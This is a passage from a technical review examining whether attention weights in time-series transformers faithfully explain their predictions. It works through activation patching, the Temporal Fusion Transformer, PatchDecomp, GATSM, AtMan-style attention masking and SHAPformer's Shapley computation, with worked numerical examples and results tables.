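CVTA's result doesn't apply to models with several layers, because attention weights in later layers apply to tokens that already combine information from other tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) examines such a model with a different kind of intervention.

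Their classifier identifies which of nine men spoke two Japanese vowels, using 12 sound measurements at each of 25 time steps. It has three transformer layers with eight heads each and classified 97.57% of the 370 test recordings correctly. The main experiment used two recordings of the same speaker. The model gave him a probability close to 1 for the first recording but only 0.107 for the second, which it misclassified as another speaker's.

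Activation patching copies some of a model's internal activations from one run into another. Kalnāre and colleagues saved the outputs of the attention heads for the first recording, inserted some of them while the model processed the second, and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct speaker rose. They patched whole layers, single heads, and single heads at one time step.

| What they copied | Rise in the correct speaker's probability |
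|---|---|
| All heads in the first layer | 0.89 |
| All heads in the second layer | 0.87 |
| All heads in the third layer | 0.82 |
| The most influential head (in the first layer) | 0.68 |
| That head at its most influential time step | 0.064 |

The sum of these separate effects doesn't equal their combined effect. The eight first-layer heads had separate effects totalling 3.40, but copying all eight together raised the probability by only 0.89. For the most influential head, the effects at the 25 time steps added up to 0.43, less than the head's full effect of 0.68. Combining the strongest single-step patches from all the heads raised the probability to 0.54 after five patches, but adding a sixth lowered it to 0.48.

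They then calculated an attention score for each time step from the same head:

Sₜ = (1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢₜ

The attention score of step *t* is the average weight that all positions give to it. The scores were highest at a few steps, most noticeably some near the end of the series. Patching had its largest effects at steps 16, 23, 1 and 21, counting from zero. Kalnāre and colleagues compared the scores with the patching effects by eye and computed no correlation. *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), a bachelor thesis with the same experiment, says that the idea of the two matching "must be discarded", but notes that both methods single out a small number of steps.

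The comparison can't settle whether the attention scores are faithful, because an attention score is assigned to the step that information comes from, whereas the patch replaces the head's output at the step that receives it. If the output at step 1 took all its information from step 24, patching step 1 could have a large effect even though step 24 had the high attention score. The two profiles could therefore disagree even if the attention weights described the head perfectly. Copying the value vectors one step at a time, instead of the head's outputs, would correspond more closely to what the attention scores measure.

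Each token in this model can also contain information from nine consecutive time steps, because three convolutional layers process the series before the first attention layer. A high attention score therefore may not point to a single step. The original recordings had between 7 and 29 steps, and the shorter ones are padded with zeros to 25. High attention near the end of a short recording could reflect its length instead of a feature of the voice.

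Patching is also a narrower test than masking. It identifies which activations from a good recording can correct the classification of a bad one, and these may not be the activations that the model relies on in ordinary cases. In a second pair of recordings, the first layer again had the largest effect (0.67), but the most influential head was a different one and raised the probability by only 0.19. The strongest steps were 0, 3, 17 and 23, of which only step 23 was also among the strongest in the first pair. Two pairs are too few to show which steps matter across the dataset.

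### Classifying from what attention selects

If attention marks the important parts of a series, a model should be able to classify well from those parts alone. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, develop this idea for transformers on single-variable series. They replace each reading with one of a few symbols, such as low, medium and high. They then combine the attention matrices from the model's heads and layers, and keep only the parts of the series that receive the most attention.

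Schwenke and Atzmueller judge the result by classification performance and by how simple the remaining series is. One of their complexity measures squares the steps between neighbouring readings, adds them up and takes the square root. By this measure, the series −1, 1, −1, 1 has a complexity of √12, or about 3.46, while −1, −1, 1, 1 has a complexity of 2. They report that their methods made the data much simpler while keeping performance similar to that of the original transformer.

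This tests accuracy after abstraction, not the weights or the original model's response to its inputs. A simplified series can be classified correctly if the selected points contain enough information about the class, even if the transformer used other points. Many series are also smooth enough that almost any well-spaced selection preserves their shape. To show that attention scores help select informative points, accuracy would need to be higher than with the same number of points chosen at random or at regular intervals.

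Their second method builds a map for each class from the attention between symbols at every pair of time positions. One entry might record how strongly "high at step 5" attended to "low at step 20" in series of that class. One can classify a new series by finding the class whose map fits it best. One variant leaves out low attention values to test whether the less-attended data can be ignored, and another penalises features that a class shares with the others.

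Here too, the maps may classify well without help from the attention weights, because which symbols occur together at which times may be enough to identify the class. With equal weights, the maps would only show how often pairs of symbols occur. If they classified equally well, the attention weights would have added nothing to the classification.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also say that their methods capture many of the original model's core decisions. Agreement with the model is closer to faithfulness than accuracy is, but two accurate classifiers will agree on most series even if they use completely different features. For example, if the transformer and the simplified method each classify 95% of series correctly, they must agree on at least 90%. The series that the transformer gets wrong are more informative, because a method that follows the model's reasoning should tend to make the same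 mistakes.

### Do averaged local scores recover temporal structure?

People often average heat maps over a test set to show how a model works in general. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that averages of ordinary attribution scores cannot faithfully recover the temporal dependencies a model has learned, and extends this criticism to attention weights. Under its criterion, an explanation should link an input to the forecast only if that input still carries information about the forecast when all other inputs are known.

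The argument uses two consecutive readings, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ equals half of x₁ plus noise. One model uses x₂ as its forecast and ignores x₁. Suppose a method scores x₁ by how much the average forecast changes with x₁ when x₂ is unknown. Raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by 0.5 on average, so x₁ gets credit even though the model never uses it. The method also gives x₁ the same score in a model that forecasts 2x₂ and one that forecasts x₂ + 0.5x₁, because both forecasts rise by 1 on average when x₁ rises by 1. Averaging over more data cannot correct these errors, so the argument is sound for methods of this kind.

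Several common methods don't calculate scores this way, however, and the paper's experiments on three models show the difference. The first model doesn't use x₁, and the second uses it directly. The third adds a multiple of x₂ − 0.5x₁ to the first model's forecast, but this term is always zero because its data have no noise. By the paper's criterion, x₁ should score zero in the first and third models and above zero in the second.

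| Method | Ignores x₁ | Uses x₁ | Extra term always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and both gradient methods handle the first two models correctly. This conflicts with the paper's first theorem. According to its proof, every form of SHAP gives x₁ a non-zero score when the forecast uses only x₂. That is true when SHAP infers a missing x₂ from x₁, but not when it fills in x₂ independently, because changing x₁ then has no effect on the forecast.

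The third model is the main evidence against gradients, but it is debatable whether its non-zero score for x₁ is a mistake. Suppose the extra term is 0.5(x₂ − 0.5x₁). When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the first and third models both forecast 1. If a sensor fault changes x₁ to 4, the first model still forecasts 1, but the third forecasts 0.5. The gradient reflects a real dependence on x₁ that does not show up in normal data, and an operator might well want to know about it.

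Since x₂ is exactly half of x₁, neither input adds information once the other is known. Under the paper's criterion, neither should then have a link to the forecast, although together they determine it completely. Real series can come close to this situation because neighbouring readings often nearly determine one another. Applying the criterion strictly could therefore leave a smooth stretch of demand with almost no links.

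Some of the verdicts in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* also depend on which scores it treats as zero. It counts TS-MULE's 0.01 in the first model as an error and Dynamask's 0.01 in the second as a correct detection. The paper never calculates attention scores for these models, so its claim about attention remains untested. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a threshold of zero would link every input to every forecast, and with any higher threshold the result would depend on the value chosen.

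As a remedy, the paper proposes a larger table that records how much each variable at each past step influences each predicted variable. The paper also averages these tables over the dataset, so its objection is to how methods calculate local scores, not to averaging. It does not specify how to calculate entries that would meet its criterion.

Averaging over windows can hide patterns that are present in individual windows. If an input raises the forecast by 1 in half the windows and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average influence is zero, and the link disappears from the proposed table. Averaging the absolute effects would keep it. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't cancel, but averaging them can hide an event whose position varies between windows. Suppose every window contains one event, equally likely to fall in any of 42 patches, and the model always gives the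 event's patch a weight of 0.9. Each window's map has a sharp peak, but the average map gives every patch a weight of about 0.024. Aligning the windows on the event before averaging would restore the peak.

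## Can a model be built so that its attention weights are a valid explanation?

Most of the attention maps examined so far came from models built mainly for accuracy. A designer can instead restrict the architecture so that the weights, or numbers calculated from them, explain the prediction. The TFT was an early attempt at this in forecasting. More recent designs remove the layers that make the TFT's weights hard to interpret.

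### The two kinds of weights in the TFT

The TFT has one set of weights over variables and another over time steps. At each step it turns every variable into a vector. A small network reads all these vectors together, along with fixed information such as the customer's identity, and a softmax converts its output into selection weights that sum to one. Each variable's vector also passes through a network of its own, and the model then adds up the results:

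combined vector at step t = Σⱼ vₜⱼ ξ̃ₜⱼ

Here vₜⱼ is the selection weight of variable *j*, and ξ̃ₜⱼ is its processed vector.

The weights over time steps come from the attention layer, whose heads all use the same values. This makes their average meaningful, because averaging the heads' outputs then gives the same result as applying the average weights once:

(1/H) Σₕ A⁽ʰ⁾V = [(1/H) Σₕ A⁽ʰ⁾] V

Suppose two heads attend to two hours with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If both heads use the values 2 and 4 for those hours, their outputs are 2.2 and 3.8, which average 3.0. Applying the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), to the same values also gives 3.0. If the second head instead used the values −10 and 1, the average output would be 1.05, but applying the average weights to the average values would give −0.75. Lim and colleagues also use only one attention layer to preserve explainability, so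 there are no successive attention matrices to multiply.

Users mostly read the selection weights as a ranking of variables. Lim and colleagues collect them over the whole test set and report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Past and future inputs have separate softmaxes, so a variable known in advance gets two scores. In the electricity data, the hour of day had a median weight of 0.46 among the past inputs and 0.74 among the future ones. Part of this difference may arise because past consumption takes some of the weight among the past inputs, while future consumption is unknown and so is not an input. The customer's identifier got a weight of 1.000 because it was the only fixed input, and a softmax over one item always gives 1.

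The median can also hide large differences between forecasts. In data on stock-market volatility, the weight on the future day of the month had a median of 0.635, but the 10th percentile was 0.069 and the 90th was 0.913.

Lim and colleagues plot the attention weights as a profile of important past steps, and also measure how far each window's attention is from the average pattern. For the S&P 500 share index, this distance was large around the 2008 financial crisis. This is a more modest use of attention, because it shows only that the model's attention changed and doesn't rank the past days by importance.

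Weights that depend on the input help the TFT forecast. When Lim and colleagues retrained the model with a learned attention matrix that was the same for every input, its error in forecasting the 90th percentile rose by more than 6% on average. Replacing the input-dependent selection weights with learned constants raised that error by about 4%. These experiments don't test whether the highest weights mark the most important inputs.

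### From the TFT's weights to its forecast

Hydrology provides a good illustration, because a river's response to rain depends on temperature. Imagine a TFT that forecasts river flow, and suppose each processed vector is a single number. At one step the selection weights are 0.5 for temperature, 0.2 for rain and 0.3 for past flow. A warmer day moves temperature's processed value from 1.0 to 1.1, while a storm moves rain's from −1.0 to 2.0. If the weights stay fixed, the changes in the combined value are

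temperature: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

rain: 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60

Rain changes the result twelve times as much as temperature does, although its weight is less than half of temperature's. The network that processes each variable can increase or reduce that variable's variation, and the selection weight doesn't include this effect.

In a real model the weights would vary, because the network that computes them takes all the variables as input. Below freezing, precipitation falls as snow and may not reach the river for weeks, so the model could lower rain's weight from 0.2 to 0.05 whenever the temperature is below zero. Temperature would then determine how much the rain counts, but a table of selection weights would show only that rain had a low weight.

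Next, the recurrent network mixes the time steps and can carry information from the whole lookback window into the vectors for future days. Another network then adds the fixed information before the model computes attention between time steps.

A gate multiplies each number in the attention output by a factor between 0 and 1. If these factors are near zero, attention contributes almost nothing, but the heat map looks the same. The model then adds the vector from before attention, normalises the sum and passes it through another nonlinear network. The residual path around the attention block connects the recurrent network's output almost directly to the forecast. The recurrent network could therefore carry a storm's effect into the forecast of tomorrow's flow even if the attention weight on the day of the storm was close to zero.

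### A synthetic load test with known importances

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) tested the TFT's selection weights on artificial electricity load data. Each sample contained two weeks of hourly data. The daily load curve was flatter on Saturdays and flatter still on Sundays, and holidays followed the Sunday pattern. The month added a small amount, and a slowly drifting multiplier rescaled the load. The models forecast the second week of load from the first week of load and both weeks of seven covariates: hour, weekday, month, holiday, the multiplier and two series of pure noise. They were trained on 100,000 samples and tested on 10,000.

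Hertel and colleagues calculated the true importances by applying SHAP to the rule that generated the data instead of to a trained model. SHAP scores an input by how much the expected output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the inputs. For the unknown inputs, they drew 1,000 alternatives from the generating process, keeping related inputs consistent. They added up the absolute scores over the test samples and converted the totals to percentages.

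They compared the result with the TFT's weights, with three versions of SHAP applied to an ordinary transformer, and with SHAPformer, their own transformer trained to forecast from incomplete inputs.

| Model and source of scores | Average error in importance (percentage points) | Importance given to noise |
|---|---|---|
| TFT, selection weights | 8.04 | Yes |
| Transformer, KernelSHAP | 11.09 | Yes |
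| Transformer, PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | Practically none |
| Transformer, WindowSHAP | 5.41 | Yes |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | Practically none |

With eight inputs, the average importance is 12.5%, so an error of 8 percentage points is large. Neither of the TFT's two sets of weights resembled the true importances, and no linear combination of the two did either. The root mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.059 for both the TFT and the ordinary transformer and 0.060 for SHAPformer, close to the 0.05 standard deviation of the random noise in the load, so poor forecasting doesn't explain the mismatch between the TFT's weights and the true importances.

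However, the error of the TFT's weights was about the same as PermutationSHAP's and smaller than KernelSHAP's. The article's main text doesn't explain how a single error was calculated from the TFT's two sets of weights, so small differences in this column mean little.

A faithful attribution can also disagree with the known answer, as in Höllig and colleagues' benchmark. For instance, a model might infer the hour from the shape of last week's load and ignore the hour covariate. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also affects the comparison with SHAPformer. Training on incomplete inputs encourages SHAPformer to use all the related inputs, and the SHAP scores of the generating rule also use all of them.

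The weight on the noise covariates is harder to defend, since they can't improve an accurate model's forecasts. The TFT's design is a likely explanation. Softmax weights never reach zero, and the network that processes a noise variable can turn every reading into nearly the same vector. The variable would then have a visible weight even though its readings had no effect on the forecast. Replacing the noise with other random values and rerunning the TFT would show whether this had happened or the model had learned to use the noise.

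Hertel and colleagues' 2025 preprint already included the test and the negative finding about the TFT. The 2026 version adds the error figures, KernelSHAP, an electricity price dataset and a measure of how much the importances change when the model is retrained. Over five training runs, the TFT's importances had an average standard deviation of 5.57 percentage points on real load data and 5.39 on prices. The figures were 1.60 and 1.82 for SHAPformer, and between 0.40 and 0.85 for the three SHAP methods applied to the ordinary transformer.

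Two users who train a TFT on the same data may therefore get noticeably different rankings of the variables. Some of this variation could reflect real differences between the trained models, because the accuracy of the TFT's load forecasts also varied more between runs than the ordinary transformer's did. The weights might then describe each model correctly, but they still wouldn't give a stable picture of which variables matter for forecasting load.

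### Splitting a forecast by patch

The TFT's weights do not explain the forecast, mainly because nonlinear layers follow them. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) avoids this by doing all the nonlinear processing of the inputs before attention, separately for each patch. Each patch contains consecutive readings of one variable. The model converts the patch into a vector, adds vectors for its position and for fixed information, and passes the result through a small network. At this stage, no patch receives information from another, except through the mean and standard deviation used to normalise each variable.

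A single attention layer then combines the patches. Its queries stand for the future patches and contain only their positions and the fixed information. Everything after attention is linear. With zₙ for the vector of input patch *n*, the normalised forecast for future patch *m* is

ŷₘ = constant + Σₙ W(Σₕ aₘₙ⁽ʰ⁾ Uₕzₙ + bₙ ⊙ zₙ)

where aₘₙ⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention weight in head *h*, Uₕ combines that head's value and output matrices, bₙ is a learned vector that gives the patch a second route to the forecast, and W is the output layer. Since W is linear, it can act on each patch's term separately. The term for patch *n* is its contribution, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to ŷₘ.

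To get the final forecast, the model multiplies the normalised forecast by the standard deviation of the lookback window and adds the window's mean. If average demand over the window is 30 gigawatts and the final forecast is 31, the mean supplies 30 of the 31, and it comes from the whole window rather than any one patch's term.

Even if the contributions sum exactly to the forecast, they also don't predict how it would change without a patch. Suppose two patches have equal attention weights and would produce forecasts of 4 and 2 if each had all the attention. Their contributions are 2 and 1, and the forecast is 3. Blocking attention to the first patch gives the second a weight of 1 and lowers the forecast to 2. The forecast falls by only 1, although the first patch contributed 2, because blocking a patch changes the attention weights used to calculate the contributions.

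PatchDecomp can't attribute anything to the fixed inputs, because their vector enters the encoding of every patch before the nonlinear processing. Each patch's contribution therefore already contains some of the fixed inputs' effect. The same applies to the position vectors. Tomioka and Yoshimura leave attribution to the fixed inputs for future work.

Tomioka and Yoshimura tested PatchDecomp's accuracy on seven common datasets with a lookback window of 512 steps. A statistical comparison of ten models placed it in the best group by squared error and the second-best by absolute error, but its relative accuracy varied widely between datasets. For forecasts 192 steps ahead, its squared error on ETTh1 was 0.383, against 0.415 for PatchTST. On ETTm1, a power-grid dataset with a reading every 15 minutes, its error was 0.569, 60% larger than PatchTST's 0.356. The two were close on electricity consumption,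 at 0.168 for PatchDecomp and 0.159 for PatchTST.

They also forecast electricity prices in five markets, using covariates such as expected demand and generation. PatchDecomp had a lower squared error than the TFT in two markets and a higher one in three. To test the explanations, they replaced the highest-scoring 5% to 15% of inputs with the variables' means and measured how far the forecast moved. In all five markets, replacing PatchDecomp's top patches moved its forecast further than replacing random patches did. This supports its ranking of the patches, with the usual reservation about replacing inputs with means.

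PatchDecomp's forecast also changed more than the TFT's did when each model lost its top inputs, but PatchDecomp may simply be more sensitive to missing patches. A fairer test would have compared removing the TFT's top inputs with removing random inputs from the same model. Tomioka and Yoshimura found that PatchDecomp emphasised roughly the same patches across five training runs, while the TFT's pattern varied considerably in some markets, as it did in Hertel and colleagues' study.

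### Splitting a prediction by variable and time step

*Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2024) introduces GATSM, a model whose output is a sum over individual cells of the input table. It extends the generalized additive model, which applies a separate curve to each variable and adds the results. GATSM first converts each reading into a single number, x̃, using a curve that is specific to the variable but the same at all time steps. Each curve is a weighted mix of 100 small functions that all variables share.

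Attention then assigns a weight to each time step. The model multiplies the converted readings by these attention weights and by learned output weights, and adds them up. There is no residual connection and no FFN afterwards, so the contribution of variable *m* at step *u* to the prediction at step *t* is

x̃ᵤₘ Σₖ aₖₜᵤ wₖₘ

where aₖₜᵤ is the attention weight in head *k*, and wₖₘ is that head's output weight for variable *m*. Summing over all variables and steps gives the prediction exactly. In classification, the sum is the internal score before the model converts it into a probability.

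In an invented example with one head, the output weights are 1 for heart rate and 2 for blood pressure.

| | Attention weight | Heart rate, x̃ | Blood pressure, x̃ | Heart-rate contribution | Blood-pressure contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Noon | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The prediction is 1.2, and all of it comes from 8 am because the two contributions at noon cancel, even though noon has 70% of the attention. So even in a model this simple, the attention weights alone don't explain the prediction. Explaining it requires the contributions, which combine the weights with the quantities they multiply.

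GATSM also differs from an ordinary additive model, in which a heart rate of 90 always contributes the same amount. In GATSM, the contribution depends on the attention weight, which the model computes from the other readings as well. If low blood pressure at noon lowered the attention weight for 8 am, the heart-rate contribution at 8 am would shrink even though that reading hadn't changed. The table of contributions would not show that blood pressure caused this.

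Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with 15 other models on eight datasets. It had the best average rank, 3.4, followed by an ordinary transformer with 4.1. GATSM's performance looks less favourable in the individual scores. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²), the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) or accuracy.

| Dataset | Measure | GATSM | Transformer |
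|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | R² | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Heartbeat | AUC | 0.843 | 0.690 |
| Mortality | AUC | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| Sepsis | AUC | 0.797 | 0.789 |
| Rainfall | R² | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Air quality | R² | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| LSST (astronomical objects) | Accuracy | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| NATOPS (gestures) | Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.967 |

GATSM did worse on all four datasets in the lower half, where Kim and colleagues found the history clearly mattered. They suspect that these datasets also contain interactions between variables that additive models can't capture. GATSM clearly won on two small datasets, where a restricted model is less likely to overfit. On one of them, Energy, a plain linear model that saw only the latest time step reached 0.482, so GATSM's advantage over the transformer there had little to do with its use of earlier time steps.

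### Supplying a neutral reference point

PatchDecomp and GATSM can divide their outputs exactly because they have no nonlinear layers after attention, apart from a fixed conversion into a probability in classification. Ouyang and colleagues keep a small nonlinear network after attention and score the attention weights with integrated gradients, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with zero attention. The scores are comparable between inputs only if the output with zero attention is the same for every input.

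In a standard transformer, the prediction with the scored head set to zero varies between inputs, because the residual connection still carries the tokens past attention and the other heads stay active. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for two recordings. With the head set to zero, it predicts 0.7 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The attention scores then add up to 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, although the original predictions are equal. A link with a score of 0.1 accounts for the whole change in prediction in the first recording and a sixth of it in the second.

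Their model detects when a person switches from one task to another. Smart glasses record head movements, blinks, rapid eye movements and changes in pupil size, and each token represents one such event. The model classifies two-second windows, almost all of which contain fewer than 30 events. The data come from 11 people, with about 12 hours of recordings and 725 labelled task changes.

Ouyang and colleagues obtain a fixed reference by using a single attention head and removing the residual connection around it. When attention is zero, the final network then receives only zeros, so its output depends only on its learned constants. If that output is 0.3, the attention scores for both recordings in the example add up to 0.5.

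A fixed reference may not be neutral in every sense, because nothing in the architecture forces the output at zero to equal the average frequency of task changes, or 0.5. If that output were 0.9, a window without a task change would get mostly negative scores and a window with one would get scores close to zero. Users should therefore report the reference output along with the scores. Integrated gradients also evaluates the network at intermediate points, such as half the actual attention, where each row of weights sums to 0.5. Such rows never occur in normal use, because the softmax makes an event's weights sum to one.

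The scores belong to links between events. An event's type and start time affect its attention weight, while its type and duration affect the value that the weight multiplies, so a high score on a blink doesn't show whether the model relied on the blink itself, when it happened or how long it lasted.

With event durations included, the model reached an average AUC of 0.909 on people it hadn't seen in training. To analyze events, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the attributions over 165 trained models, with 15 random starts for each of the 11 people left out in turn. The average gives a more stable picture of the task, but it may not describe the one model that a user installs.

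### What the restrictions cost

PatchDecomp's restrictions limit how its inputs can interact. Suppose hot weather raises demand on working days, when offices run their air conditioning, but not on holidays. An ordinary transformer can combine the temperature and the holiday flag in its FFN. PatchDecomp encodes them separately, so the flag can change temperature's contribution only through the softmax, where a higher weight on the flag lowers the weight on temperature. This also lowers the weight of every other patch in that head by the same proportion, because the ratio between two patches' weights depends only on the query and their two keys. Using several heads loosens this restriction, because one head can specialise in temperature and holidays, but the model remains less flexible than one with an FFN after attention.

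Patch size involves another trade-off. The encoder can combine readings freely within a patch, for instance to recognise a sudden rise, so longer patches let the model capture more complex patterns. However, the explanation can't separate the readings inside a patch. Shorter patches make the explanation more detailed but give the encoder fewer readings to combine. GATSM is the extreme case of short patches, since it scores every reading separately and can recognise a rise only through its attention weights.

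Ouyang and colleagues' model can combine information from several events after attention, but it has only one attention head and no residual connection. Residual connections make deep networks easier to train, so this design suits a one-layer model with short inputs better than a large pretrained forecaster. Adding a second attention layer would also bring back the problem of tracing mixed tokens to the input.

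The TFT keeps more of its flexibility but isn't always more accurate. On Hertel and colleagues' real load data, its error was 391 megawatts, compared with 263 for the ordinary transformer, though it was slightly more accurate on electricity prices. They attribute part of the load error to large misses before Christmas, because the TFT's attention can't use information about holidays later in the forecast week, a restriction unrelated to making the weights readable.

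Any accuracy lost to an exact decomposition therefore has to be measured on the data at hand, by training an ordinary model alongside the restricted one. PatchDecomp was no less accurate than PatchTST on ETTh1, but its forecasts were much worse on ETTm1.

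## Can attention be used to remove inputs instead of being read as importance?

PatchDecomp and GATSM restrict the model so that its attention weights are easier to interpret. Another approach blocks attention to part of the input instead of interpreting the weights. For example, if no other token can attend to the tokens for last Tuesday, the forecast can't use Tuesday's readings. An experimenter can therefore block Tuesday, run the model again and score Tuesday by how much the forecast changes. Unlike an ordinary masking test, this doesn't require a made-up value to replace the missing readings.

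The experimenter blocks a token by replacing its query-key products with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token gets no weight and the softmax divides all the attention among the other tokens. Causal decoders use the same method to hide later tokens from earlier ones.

### From weakening tokens to blocking them

The idea comes from work on text and images. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) explains large generative models without computing gradients, because computing them takes almost twice as much memory as an ordinary run. The method weakens attention to one input token at a time, in every layer and head, and records how much the model's loss on a chosen output rises. For the sentence "Ben likes to eat burgers and", weakening attention to "burgers" raised the loss on the next word, "fries", the most.

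AtMan multiplies a token's query-key products by 0.1 instead of blocking the token completely. The earlier example shows the difference. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday had scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax, and values of 0.1, 3 and −1.

| Treatment of Monday | Weight on Monday | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.71 |
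| Weakened (2 becomes 0.2) | 0.247 | 0.550 | 0.202 | 1.47 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.92 |

Monday contributes only 0.07 to the original output, but blocking it raises the output by 1.21 because most of its attention weight moves to Tuesday. A removal score therefore measures both what a token adds and how much it reduces the weights of the other tokens.

Multiplying a token's score by 0.1 doesn't always reduce its weight. Wednesday's score is 0, so the multiplication changes nothing and AtMan would find no effect. A token with a negative score would gain weight, because its score would move closer to zero.

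In a parameter search on photographs, Deiseroth and colleagues found that complete masking always did worse than weakening. Their benchmark compared the explanations with the outlines of labelled objects, so this result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

They also found that removing one image patch often had little effect because neighbouring patches held the same information, so they weakened all sufficiently similar patches together. Time series have the same problem, and experimenters can deal with it by removing whole days.

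### Closing the other routes

As with zeroed attention weights, a token blocked in only one layer can still affect the output through other routes. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) therefore blocks image patches in every attention layer.

In some forecasters, inputs can affect the forecast without passing through attention. PatchTST's output layer uses every patch's final vector, so a blocked patch can still reach the forecast through its own residual path. The user would have to remove that vector from the output layer too. In the TFT, the recurrent network spreads each reading to later steps before attention begins. If a model normalises each window, a blocked reading still affects the other tokens through the mean and standard deviation, unless the user recomputes both without it.

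Removing an input is easier in an encoder-decoder model. Its forecasts use information from the past only through cross-attention, so blocking a past token there and in the encoder prevents it from affecting the forecast directly or through other tokens.

### Shapley values

Removing one group of inputs at a time doesn't divide a forecast consistently. Suppose a model produces these forecasts from different combinations of past load and a holiday flag:

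| Available inputs | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Past load only | 130 |
| Holiday flag only | 90 |
| Both | 110 |

With both inputs present, removing only past load lowers the forecast by 20, and removing only the holiday flag raises it by 20. Their scores are therefore +20 and −20, which sum to zero, although the two inputs together raise the forecast by 10.

Shapley values solve this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the changes:

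| Order | Change from past load | Change from holiday flag |
|---|---|---|
| Past load first | 130 − 100 = +30 | 110 − 130 = −20 |
| Holiday flag first | 110 − 90 = +20 | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| Average | +25 | −15 |

The scores now sum to 10. For *n* groups, the score of group *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all subsets that don't contain *i*, |S| is the number of groups in S, and f(S) is the forecast from those groups alone. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in S come before *i*.

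Shapley values are the only scores that add up to the total change, are equal for groups with identical effects, are zero for a group that never changes the output, and, for a sum of two outputs, equal the sums of the separate scores. SHAP applies them to a model's predictions. Most models can't run on a subset of their inputs, so SHAP software usually fills in the missing inputs with many samples from other data and averages the results.

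### How SHAPformer computes them

SHAPformer, the forecaster whose importance scores came closest to the known ones in the synthetic load test, uses attention to block inputs instead. Hertel and colleagues built it as an encoder-decoder transformer that forecasts one week of hourly values from the previous week. On the real load data, its inputs are in 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days of load and one for each of six covariates.

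Each token holds all the variables at one hour, so blocking a token can't remove a single variable, such as temperature. SHAPformer therefore has an extra attention step that builds each hour's token from its variables and can remove any covariate by giving it a weight of zero. To remove a day of load, the model blocks that day's 24 tokens in the encoder and in cross-attention. This also removes the day's covariates, but Hertel and colleagues assume that losing them has a negligible effect once the load is missing.

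During training, each group has a 50% chance of being absent from each example. The model therefore learns to forecast from any combination of groups, including a few covariates with no past load. All 8,192 (2¹³) combinations are equally likely, so on average the model receives the complete input in only one of every 8,192 examples.

To explain a forecast, SHAPformer runs on all 8,192 subsets of its inputs. Hertel and colleagues then compute Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for inputs that belong to groups. The calculation first treats past load as a single group alongside the six covariates, then divides that group's score among the seven days.

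### Accuracy and speed

The journal version reports these results. Forecast error is the root mean squared error, and the explanation times are for a single forecast.

| | Electricity load | Electricity price | Synthetic load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, ordinary transformer | 263.1 MW | 35.79 €/MWh | 0.059 |
| Error, SHAPformer | 265.9 MW | 33.00 €/MWh | 0.060 |
| Training, ordinary transformer | 0.26 h | 0.18 h | 0.90 h |
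| Training, SHAPformer | 3.46 h | 0.38 h | 10.55 h |
| Explanation, PermutationSHAP | 484 s | 789 s | 1,124 s |
| Explanation, WindowSHAP | 3.54 s | 5.89 s | 7.84 s |
| Explanation, SHAPformer | 0.60 s | 0.73 s | 21.90 s |

Training on incomplete inputs raised the error by about 1% on load and lowered it by about 8% on prices. Hertel and colleagues report the same load figures in their preprint.

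On the load data, SHAPformer was about 800 times as fast as PermutationSHAP, mostly because it groups the inputs. PermutationSHAP treats 2,184 values as separate inputs and needs about 4.4 million model runs per explanation. WindowSHAP uses the same 13 groups as SHAPformer but replaces removed inputs with sampled data, and it was 137 times as fast as PermutationSHAP. Blocking inputs instead of replacing them with sampled data made SHAPformer about six times as fast as WindowSHAP.

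The extra training on the load data took 3.2 hours. On comparable hardware, SHAPformer would make up that time after about 24 explanations compared with PermutationSHAP, but only after about 3,900 compared with WindowSHAP. On the synthetic data, with 14 groups and a larger model, SHAPformer was slower than WindowSHAP.

SHAPformer also evaluates every subset, while the other two methods estimate the scores from ten random orders. Here, "exact" means the scores have no sampling error, given the chosen groups and the model's own forecasts from incomplete inputs.

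### Pretrained forecasters that accept missing inputs

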